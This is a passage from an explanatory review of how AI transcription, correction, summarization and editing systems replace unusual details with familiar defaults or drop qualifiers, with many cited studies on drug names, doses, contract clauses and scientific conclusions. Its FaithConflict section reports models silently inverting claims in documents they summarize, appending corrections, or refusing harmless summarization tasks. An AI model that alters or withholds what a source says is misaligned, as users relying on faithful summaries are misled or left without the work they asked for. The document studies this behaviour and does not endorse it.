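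A character error rate hides such changes because it counts every character equally. On a page of 3,000 characters, a rate of 1.7% means about 50 are wrong. Changing a cure period from 10 days to 30 alters one character and adds 0.03 percentage points to the rate. A model that correctly guesses forty smudged letters but changes one figure will score better than a program that gets those letters wrong and the figure right.

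One of the specialized models, Surya, corrected Spanish spelling less often than the others, but when a word was unclear, it often produced an English one. A model's default can therefore come from its training text and be wrong for the document it is reading. The study gives examples of all these errors but does not count them or test whether the substituted names were more common than the originals.

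### Altered letters in Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues printed pages of Ancient Greek and Arabic prose with the words or the letters rearranged, then compared how five vision-language models and two traditional programs read them. Rearranging whole words had little effect, but rearranging letters had a large one. The letter results shown here are for the most extreme version, in which the researchers shuffled the letters of each sentence among its words.

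| Median rise in character error rate, in percentage points | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional programs | 2.8 to 6.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Vision-language models | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |

Even the least affected vision-language model lost more accuracy than either traditional program. That shows how much these models depend on familiar letter sequences, but it is weak evidence that they restored original words. The shuffle was so thorough that no original word was left to recover, and the researchers caution that the models may simply be bad at reading unfamiliar strings.

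The researchers' scans of real, unaltered books give better evidence about the direction of the errors. When a vision-language model misread a Greek word, it produced another real word 27% of the time, compared with 17% and 21% for the traditional programs. In Arabic, the figures were 45%, against 22% and 34%. The Arabic gap remained when the researchers looked only at words that every system had misread, so it wasn't caused by the models failing on easier words. A real word is harder to notice as an error than a garbled one, but it isn't necessarily more common than the word on the page, and the study did not compare their frequencies.

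The researchers also tested whether the models made such errors by ignoring the page. They compared the probability of each wrong word with and without the image, as context-aware decoding compares a model with and without a document. For olmOCR-2-7B in Greek, the image contributed less to whole-word substitutions than to small misreadings, as one would expect if the model had supplied the word from its prior. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the substitutions than to the misreadings, so two models can produce similar fluent errors for different reasons.

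### Drug names and doses in speech

Speech recognition depends on expectation even more than reading does, because sound is often ambiguous. "Fifteen" and "fifty" can be hard to tell apart in a noisy room. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that several written versions may fit the same audio, so a recognizer combines the sound with word patterns learned from past data. Modern recognizers such as OpenAI's Whisper generate the transcript token by token, as a vision-language model does. Older ones usually relied on word statistics too, so speech has no close equivalent of docTR as a baseline.

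Speech recognizers have the most trouble with rare words, including drug names and other medical terms. *OWSM-Biasing* (2025) reports that one recognizer did especially badly on words that appeared fewer than 50 times in its training data. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, scored several recognizers on a fixed list of 19,373 drug, diagnosis, symptom and injury terms. On recordings of accented English, a small version of Whisper got 23% of all words wrong but 31% of the medical terms. MedASR, a recognizer trained on physicians' dictation, got 18% of all words and 19% of the medical terms wrong, which suggests that the right training data can remove most of the gap.

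These figures show which spoken words are transcribed incorrectly but not what replaces them, so they can't distinguish normalization from garbling. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) has the same limit. It reports that a recognizer got 58.8% of rare words wrong, but it sorts errors by how common the spoken word is, not the word written in its place. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* complained of misspelled "less common medications", which sounds more like garbling.

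Errors can also replace a common detail with a less common one. In *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026), a program for reading handwritten prescriptions misread Napa, a common brand of paracetamol in Bangladesh, as a morphine product. Any test of whether errors tend toward standard details has to count mistakes like this too.

Researchers have paid less attention to doses than to names. Behling's term list excludes single-word entries that contain no letters, so an error in a bare "500" counts toward the overall error rate but not the medical one. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a tool that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories. It made 46 errors in 2,160 items, some of them in drug strengths, and the researchers suggest that it may have confused close values such as 145 mg and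 160 mg. They don't say which value replaced which. Some errors of this kind never reach the clinical note. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, about a fifth of transcript errors did.

### When a language model tidies the transcript

Many systems pass the recognizer's transcript to a language model for correction. Often this model receives only the text, not the audio, so it can't distinguish an odd phrase that the speaker said clearly from a mumbled one that the recognizer misheard. The final transcript then depends much more on which wording the model rates as likely.

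Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe 300 English medical dictations and two sets of Russian recordings, then correct its own drafts with or without the audio. The model introduced at least one error into 13% of the entirely correct medical drafts without the audio, compared with 2% with it. For the two Russian sets, the figures were 16% and 32% without the audio, and no more than 3% with it. The text-only prompt had told the model to fix only likely mistakes and to leave a passage alone if unsure.

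Three of their examples show the same expectations doing harm and good:

| Speaker said | Text given to the corrector | Corrected without audio | Corrected with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss of hair | loss of hair | loss of hearing | loss of hair |
| oxiconazole | oxyconosol | oxycontin | oxiconazole |
| Forxiga | forxa | Forxiga | forxa |

The second row is the closest example of an unusual detail being turned into a standard one. The corrector replaced a garbled version of "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, with the name of a far better-known drug, an opioid. In the third row, the corrector used the same kind of knowledge to recover the right drug, which the version with audio failed to do.

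The usual score, word error rate, again does not show the harm. On the medical dictations, correction lowered it by 0.9 percentage points without the audio and 0.8 with it, because correction fixed more errors than it introduced. The 13% figure also needs some caution, because it includes spelling changes that don't affect meaning, it rests on a small number of correct drafts, and the two versions had different prompts. Voxtral, a second model, rarely edited anything and did not show the same pattern.

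Few studies have tested whether corrections favor more common words. In one set of Russian synthetic-speech recordings on scientific topics, text-only correction reduced the share of specialist terms transcribed correctly from 69.0% to 66.1%. Kudryavtsev and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage is to rare words, but they did not tabulate the replacements. A corrector with relevant knowledge can instead recover rare terms. *MedAstra* (2026) reports that a transcript contained 59% of the rare medical terms in a test set, and that correction raised this to 72% with one medical system and 82% with another. These recall figures don't show how many correct terms each system made wrong.

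AI tools can also reverse medical meaning. *AI_LectureNote* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a student-built tool that turned recordings of Korean medical lectures into readable study notes. Either the speech recognizer or the language model that tidied its text changed the meaning of 34 of 282 sentences with one recognizer and 36 with another. In one case, preventing hypokalemia (low potassium) became preventing hyperkalemia (high potassium). Several such terms were transcribed correctly by every recognizer but came out wrong in the same way after tidying. These repeated errors suggest that the language model is biased toward certain terms, although one annotator judged only four lectures and the tool also corrected some of the recognizers' mistakes.

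Dictation products now offer settings that tidy up speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested modes that remove fillers, repetitions and self-corrections from everyday messages. Gemini's version cut the error rate on quiet recordings from 6.9% to 3.9%, the best result in the comparison. The researchers scored the output against the script the speaker had meant to read, so removing a spoken slip counted as an improvement. Removing slips suits an email, but a doctor who says "fifty, sorry, four point five milligrams" depends on the software to delete the right number. The test did not examine doses.

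### What misspelled words leave untested

Much of this evidence concerns misspelled or rare words, so it is only indirect evidence of how models treat atypical terms. "Prbolem" is not a word, and the obvious correction is "problem". An unusual dose of 4.5 mg is legible and correctly written, and it would be ordinary in a letter about another drug. FaithC4 does not test whether models change such a dose, because Lee and colleagues altered only words made entirely of letters and left numbers unchanged.

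On a clear page, models probably copy unusual doses more reliably than misspellings. A misspelling such as "prbolem" hardly ever appears in a model's training text, whereas low doses of naltrexone do appear, even if 50 mg is much more common. A model should therefore be less likely to change 4.5 mg than "prbolem", and good models copied even scrambled words correctly well over 90% of the time. The advantage for unusual doses could disappear on a faint scan or a noisy recording.

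A direct test would change the value and keep the spelling the same. Researchers would run the paired test on pages printed at several levels of blur, using, for example, a clinic letter with 4.5 mg in one copy and 50 mg in the other. If models normalize unusual values, changes toward the default should increase faster than changes away from it as the print gets harder to read.

For speech, one person would record both versions, and the researchers would keep the transcripts from before and after tidying to find out which step changed the dose. *Beyond WER* (2026) similarly pairs clean and noisy recordings of the same consultation to study noise. In one pair, the transcript of the noisy recording gained the sentence "I take Metformin", which was invented rather than normalized from something the speaker said.

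Such a test would have to be large. If a system changes one unusual dose in every hundred, 300 pages with one such dose each would produce about three changes, too few to show whether the changes tend toward standard doses. Even if the system made no changes in 300 pages, the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

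## Changes made while shortening and repeatedly editing

A model can lose an unusual term when it shortens a document, even if it starts from a perfect transcript. Many contract clauses consist of a rule, an exception to the rule and a condition for relying on the exception. Models tend to keep the rule because it makes a complete sentence. The exception and the condition look like details, and if a model drops them, the rule often reads like the standard clause.

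### An indemnity clause in three steps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. In this invented example, a software supplier's usual indemnity covers every claim that its software infringes a third party's intellectual property, as long as the customer gives prompt notice. One customer's negotiated version excludes patent claims and sets a strict deadline for that notice. A model shortens the negotiated version three times, each time working from the text in the row above.

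| Version | Text | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier shall indemnify the customer against third-party claims that the software infringes intellectual property rights, except patent claims, provided that the customer gives written notice within 10 business days of receiving the claim. | None |
| Summary | The supplier covers third-party intellectual property claims, except patent claims, if the customer gives prompt notice. | The 10-day deadline and the need for writing |
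| Short summary | The supplier covers third-party intellectual property claims, subject to an exception and to notice. | The subject of the exception and the need for speed |
| One line | The supplier covers third-party intellectual property claims. | Any sign of an exception or condition |

The summary normalizes the notice deadline by replacing "10 business days" with the usual term, "prompt". The short summary then omits the patent exclusion, but its reader at least knows to check the contract. The one-line version also only leaves details out, but the resulting line would be an equally fair summary of the supplier's usual clause. A customer relying on it might expect the supplier to pay for a patent lawsuit, or might lose cover by giving notice after three weeks.

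Dropping a qualifier is normalization if the remaining words state the default, and omission if they leave the clause incomplete. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's audit, a non-compete clause lost its 50-mile limit, which would count as normalization only if most such clauses had no distance limit.

This complicates the test of direction. A model that deleted every "except" and "provided that" would turn many negotiated clauses into standard ones, even if it had no bias toward standard terms. A test could separate deletion from bias by using negotiated clauses that leave out a standard exception. Suppose the usual indemnity excludes patent claims and the negotiated one covers them. Deleting words from the negotiated clause can't create an exclusion, so a summary that excluded patent claims would show a bias toward the usual form.

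Researchers have started to build test documents around this weakness. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes finance texts in which every claim has a narrow scope, such as a 12% rise in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in one region during one quarter. The expected error is a summary that reports the rise as if it applied everywhere.

### Broader conclusions in science summaries

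The most detailed measurements of lost qualifiers come from science, where abstracts limit their findings much as contracts limit promises. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most summarized 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones. The rest summarized 100 full medical articles.

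A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity (as in "parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense (which extends it beyond the people studied), or recommended an action. All other conclusions counted as restricted.

One original abstract concluded that dulaglutide, given weekly at 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The patients were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of them already taking metformin or insulin, and the drug had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary made only the general claim that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the dose, the placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

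Peters and Chin-Yee also counted summaries that narrowed a broad conclusion. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had restricted conclusions that a summary could broaden, but only 20 had broad conclusions that it could narrow. The table shows each count as a share of its group because the raw counts would exaggerate the imbalance between broadening and narrowing.

| Model | Restricted conclusions made broad | Broad conclusions made restricted |
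|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o were clearly biased toward broad conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 changed both kinds of conclusion at similar rates, so their errors show little bias in either direction, although 20 abstracts are too few to be sure.

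Most models broadened more conclusions when prompted not to introduce inaccuracies, and the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. With this prompt, DeepSeek broadened 67 of the 80 restricted conclusions, up from 29, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8, down from 14. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. Jeripity Venkata's models always followed an instruction to use only the document. His instruction named the source to use, whereas a general request for accuracy doesn't specify that a detail such as the 26 weeks must stay in.

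Lowering the model's temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.

A short text can keep the scope of its source. Experts had also summarized the 100 full articles for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

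For contracts and clinical notes, the study is good evidence that models drop qualifiers. It is weaker evidence that they replace unusual details with standard ones, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader version of a claim was also the more common one. Their definition of a broadened claim also includes a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which matters less than omitting a dose.

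Summaries may exaggerate a source's general, unquantified claims because models interpret them more broadly than intended. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests this possibility, having found that laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret such claims differently. This doesn't explain the 71 abstracts that Llama 3.3 broadened, since those contained no such claims.

Some of the loss happens before a model is involved. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that articles state their main result more strongly in the conclusion than in the discussion, and warns that a model working from abstracts may therefore sound too certain. A summary could match the abstract and still overstate the study, just as the one-line indemnity is a fair summary of a text that had already lost its details.

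### Newer models and research reports

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's design on the models of late 2026. The closest newer work, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examines reports that models compile from many sources. It uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited documents allow. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from those documents and another looked for limits and contradictions. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

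On the largest of four question sets, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. So the problem persists in models newer than those of early 2025, but these rates don't apply to the summary of a single contract, because a research agent has to reconcile sources that disagree and may not have read them. GPT Luna 5.6, for example, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The scale also measures only overstatement, not how often the systems were too cautious.

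Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, measured how often models make unstudied questions sound studied and how often they do the reverse. He asked models about 40 unanswered research questions. When asked for a separate judgment, GPT-6-Astra correctly called 98% of them unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of its ordinary answers made the question sound partly studied. The opposite error was much rarer. When Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, models correctly described it as studied in 88 to 100% of ordinary answers.

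This drift goes only toward the familiar. GPT-6-Astra's separate judgments show that it had identified the unusual fact before leaving it out. Building the answer from those judgments and from separate checks of the cited papers raised its rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. By analogy, a lawyer might do better asking for a clause's exceptions and deadlines one at a time than asking for an accurate summary.

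### Compressing a text into vectors

Some systems shorten text without producing a readable summary. To save computing time on long documents, a compressor model turns the text into a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder model works from these instead of the words. *When Less is More* (2026) tested how well such a system preserves a text by having the decoder rebuild the original, word for word, from the vectors.

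The researchers trained nine compressors with 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each came in three versions, which replaced every 4, 16 or 64 tokens with one vector, making 27 setups. The main experiments all used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the decoder.

The researchers separated two kinds of failure. In "knowledge overwriting", a familiar fact replaces the one in the source, so that a white strawberry becomes red. They tested for this by asking questions about passages containing deliberately false facts, such as Einstein's birth in France. In "semantic drift", the words remain but their relations change. For example, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny." This resembles a contract problem, because the exception is still there but now applies to the wrong party.

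The table compares two of the Llama compressors. The overlap score (BLEU) measures how many short word sequences the rebuilt text shares with the original, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Tokens per vector | Compressor size | Overlap score | Altered facts correct | Relations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 billion | 0.90 | 83% | 82% |
| 4 | 90 billion | 0.97 | 71% | 64% |
| 16 | 3 billion | 0.81 | 82% | 83% |
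| 16 | 90 billion | 0.86 | 65% | 60% |
| 64 | 3 billion | 0.29 | 62% | 41% |
| 64 | 90 billion | 0.33 | 53% | 28% |

At every level of compression, the larger model reconstructed more wording but got more questions wrong. Compressors with around 3 to 4 billion parameters generally did best. The smallest did about as well at 4 tokens per vector but fell behind at 64.

To look for a cause, the researchers measured how widely each compressor spread information across its vectors. They used effective rank:

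erank(Z) = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here Z is the set of vectors, and pᵢ is direction i's share of their total strength. The effective rank is 4 if four directions share the strength equally, and 1 if one direction has all of it. Larger compressors had higher effective ranks, and after early training, higher ranks were associated with more errors on altered facts. Removing some of the weakest directions improved fidelity, but removing too many damaged the text. The researchers think a broad memory keeps likely alternatives, such as a red strawberry, close enough to compete with the fact in the source.

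Like a smudged scan, compression leaves less evidence to weigh against the prior in the odds calculation. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the prior's effect. Larger compressors also did worse on relations, which often have no familiar answer to substitute, so a general loss of accuracy may explain part of the drop on altered facts. The main results also lack matching scores for unaltered facts, which a paired test would need.

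These results matter for products that compress documents internally before answering questions. On one set of questions that required combining several facts, answers scored 33 out of 100 with the full text, 24 after compression by the smallest Qwen model and 15 after compression by the largest. The results don't show that larger chatbots write less faithful summaries. A chatbot normally has the full text available while it writes, and its summary may rephrase the source, whereas this experiment counted any change in wording as a loss.

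### Repeated edits in DELEGATE-52

Contracts and patient records can also change when a model edits them, because each edit may require it to write out the whole document again, including the parts that should stay the same. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation.

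The researchers tested models on edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would end with the original ledger. The researchers chained ten pairs of edits and reversals, for 20 interactions in total, and started a new session each time so that the model saw only the current files. A program for each field then compared the facts in the final document with those in the original. It ignored a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg, but penalized a change to 800 g.

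| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Average loss for these three | 4.9 | 24.8 |

The average loss for all 19 models was about 50%. Most of it came from occasional large errors rather than gradual decline. Rounds in which a model lost at least 10 points accounted for at least 80% of its total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had included such a round, so most of its documents had no major damage.

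Scores were lower for longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. All four models tested with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code did worse than without them, with GPT 5.4 falling from 71.5 to 68.3. These models often rewrote whole files, even though tools in principle allow a model to change one line and leave the rest alone.

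In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test and noted that commercial products can add checks and specialized tools that the experiment lacked. Newer models have since replaced all three in the table, but they seem to have no public scores. They probably lose less, since OpenAI's score had already risen from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

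DELEGATE-52 doesn't show whether the errors move toward the default. Laban and colleagues divided each loss into deletion and corruption by counting items such as ledger entries:

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Coverage is the number of items still present as a share of the original number. If 95 of 100 ledger entries remain and the document scores 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.20. For the weakest models, deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, it caused 22 to 27%, so most of their loss came from items that remained but were corrupted. Those errors are harder to notice because the document doesn't get shorter.

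Corruption covers any wrong value, whether or not it is the usual one. The researchers also sorted failures under 11 labels. One label, "templated completion", might include standard text that replaced the original, but they grouped it with other kinds of corruption and gave no separate figure for it. The benchmark is public, so someone could rerun it and count how many of the wrong values are the usual ones.

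### Chains of summaries

When a model edits or summarizes its own earlier output, any error becomes part of the next source. A small bias can then grow. Suppose each step changes an atypical term to the default 2% of the time, and changes a default term to something else 0.1% of the time. In a single pass over 300 documents of each kind, that would produce about six changes toward the default and probably none away from it. After 20 steps, ignoring any changes back, the share of atypical terms changed would be

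1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

or about 100 documents, compared with 2%, or six documents, for the default terms. A chain could therefore reveal a bias that a single pass would need thousands of documents to measure well.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) looked for this kind of drift by having models pass texts along a chain. The texts tended to move toward certain states, called attractors, which depended on the model, the instructions and the starting text. But the study tracked only toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and a text can become more neutral in tone while every deadline stays correct. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information became distorted in chains consisting mainly of translations, which is more like the damage in DELEGATE-52 than evidence that texts drift in a particular direction.

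Readers may not notice the losses. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either an original text or a version that AI had rewritten 100 times. They found the rewritten texts more polished and credible, although these conveyed the facts less well and included fewer points of view.

People also lose information when they summarize summaries, but not always the qualifiers. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) had people summarize research papers, then summarize one another's summaries. Repeated summarizing damaged outcomes and conclusions the most, and side details such as a study's duration less. This is nearly the reverse of the indemnity example, where the main rule lasted longest, so a test should record lost rules as well as lost exceptions.

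None of these experiments followed a contract term or a dose. An experiment that did could start one chain of edits with a cure period of 10 business days and another with 30 days. If both chains tended to end at 30 days, the model would be drifting toward the default, whereas scattered values would suggest random errors. The edits should also vary from round to round, because repeating one instruction could make a model look safer than it would be in normal use. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single pair of edits ten times, it kept about 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the edits varied.

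## How training to correct false claims affects summaries

A model may read an unusual statement correctly and still not report it, because developers train chatbots to avoid repeating false or harmful claims. That training is useful when someone asks whether a vaccine alters human DNA, since the model should answer that it doesn't. But a faithful summary of an article claiming that the vaccine does alter DNA has to include that claim.

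### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Post-training usually starts with supervised examples, which are requests paired with good answers for the model to imitate. According to *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), even this stage can teach a model to attend less to the text supplied with a request, because the model can reproduce some of the answers from its earlier training without using that text.

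Preference training follows. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better and the other as worse. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), which applies DPO to summaries of patient records, gives the standard formula. For one pair, training lowers this loss:

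loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺ | x) ÷ p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) ÷ p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here x is the request with any attached document, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. p is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before DPO. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1).

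The DPO formula doesn't measure whether a summary agrees with its document, so what the model learns depends on the choice of pairs. *TrueBrief* (2026) marks summaries with invented material as the worse answers, which trains a model to be more faithful. But suppose raters compare two summaries of the vaccine article, one that repeats the claim that the vaccine alters DNA and one that says it doesn't. If they prefer the second as less harmful, DPO makes such corrections more likely, and the model may also correct other documents that it should only report. Chu, Qu and colleagues would side with those raters. Their paper, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), counts it as a safety failure when a model faithfully translates or summarizes harmful material.

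### Measuring the effect with FaithConflict

Zahraei and colleagues wrote FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 document pairs. The documents average 264 words, and each presents one claim, in three places, as the conclusion of a large study. Each pair has a confirming version, which agrees with what models have learned, and an opposing version, which contradicts it. In one pair, the confirming version says that infants should sleep on their backs, and the opposing version says they should sleep on their stomachs.

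The pairs fall into three groups. The safety group (386 pairs) contains health and science misinformation and social stereotypes. The capability group (248) contains harmless factual and mathematical errors. The subjective group (306) covers contested questions in politics, history and science.

The researchers asked 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from eight model families for one-sentence summaries. Some families had checkpoints from several stages of post-training. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted each summary into one of eight kinds. The table illustrates these kinds with invented summaries of a document in which a study confirms that the Sun orbits the Earth.

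| Kind of output | Example | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Report with separate note | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
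| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | In a fictional study, the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

The main measure compares the percentage of faithful outputs on the two versions:

FaithGap = faithfulness rate on confirming documents − faithfulness rate on opposing documents

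For GPT-4o, this was 99.1 − 78.6 = 20.5 percentage points.

Refusals and corrections widen the FaithGap even though readers can see them, so the gap doesn't measure how often a model silently changes a claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points, but on opposing safety documents it refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim only 1.3% of the time. The DPO version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, had a similar gap of 31.2 points but silently inverted 46.9% of the same claims, producing fluent summaries with the opposite meaning.

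The judge's sorting seems sound. On 100 sampled outputs, it agreed every time with the majority of five human annotators about whether the output was faithful. But all 100 came from one model, and *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's knowledge can bias its decisions when a document contradicts that knowledge.

### Which claims and models produce a gap

All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Each was faithful to at least 94% of the confirming documents, so they could all do the task. The average gap was 30.7 points in the safety group and 16.8 in the capability group. It was −0.4 in the subjective group, where the questions are contested and a model with no firm belief has nothing to correct.

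The capability group is the closest match to the case of a changed figure in a contract, because many of its documents contain a harmless wrong number. For example, one gives the determinant of a small matrix as 11 when it is −1. GPT-4o reversed about 16 of the 248 opposing claims in this group without saying so, and none of the confirming ones. As in normalization, all these changes were toward what the model would predict, but here the predicted version was also the true one.

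Larger models generally had larger gaps. Llama-3.1's rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs and are better at detecting a conflict. But size alone doesn't widen the gap. Before DPO, Tulu-3's was 6.3 points at 8 billion parameters and 4.2 at 70 billion. The gap doesn't simply rise with ability either, since DeepSeek-V3 (15.8 points) and GPT-4o (20.5) both had smaller gaps than the larger Llama.

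When the researchers instead asked for the document's conclusion exactly as written, most open models had small gaps, but Claude's gap grew to 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Software that extracts contract clauses makes a similar request.

### Which stage of training widens the gap

Four of the models had checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

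| Model | FaithGap after supervised examples | After DPO | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled every gap and made the errors harder to see. On opposing safety documents, Tulu-3 70B's faithfulness fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

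Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference pairs mark faithful summaries of opposing documents as the worse answers. They have not shown this, and their tests give it mixed support.

One test compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one trained with safety data and one without. Removing that data reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points in the safety group and from 21.8 to 20.2 overall. Safety data therefore explains some of the gap, but about four-fifths remained even in the safety group. This may be because the filter removed answers containing refusals, warnings and similar behavior but kept those that simply corrected a fact. A model could learn a general habit of correcting errors from the remaining answers.

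Another test used Tulu-3's reward model, which scores answers for use in training. Each pair contained a faithful and an unfaithful answer built from templates. The model scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of subjective pairs and 78.6% of safety pairs, but in only 23.1% of pairs involving plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. These results are more consistent with a tendency to correct false claims than with a general preference for altering documents.

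Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) also found a similar shift in small models. In *Rewired or Gated?*, they compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after post-training. They gave each model a false claim, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and checked whether it followed the prompt or its own knowledge.

| Form of the false fact | Followed before post-training | Followed after post-training |
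|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 65% to 87% | 22% to 37% |
| Short supporting passage | 98% to 100% | 88% to 99% |

Mostly the same attention heads determined which of the two sources the model followed before and after training, but training changed how much influence each head had. The second row partly conflicts with FaithConflict, whose long, consistent documents should have been persuasive. The small models and harmless facts may explain the difference. However, a contract often states a cure period in one sentence with no supporting argument, and post-training made these models more likely to reject claims in that form.

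### Reasoning before the summary

Asking models to reason step by step before summarizing widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Llama-3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But the gap narrowed by 1 to 5 points for all four Tulu-3 checkpoints trained with DPO.

Claude's gap stayed about the same, but only because its summaries became less faithful to both versions. Its faithfulness rate fell from 66.7% to 10.3% on opposing documents and from 99.0% to 42.4% on confirming ones. Claude often described the document as fabricated, satirical or hypothetical. The researchers had made the documents up, so these descriptions had some basis, but a reader still wouldn't have learned clearly what the document said.

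The written reasoning doesn't reliably alert readers to a changed claim either. Claude's reasoning usually included an argument that the source was misinformation, which makes the disagreement visible. In 13.4% of GPT-4o's responses to opposing documents, the reasoning covered matters such as structure or style and never mentioned changing the claim.

### When an instruction to be faithful backfires

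Zahraei and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by telling 15 models to report only what the document states, without adding any knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. The table gives the share of opposing documents that six of these models summarized faithfully.

| Model | Ordinary request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% |
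| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
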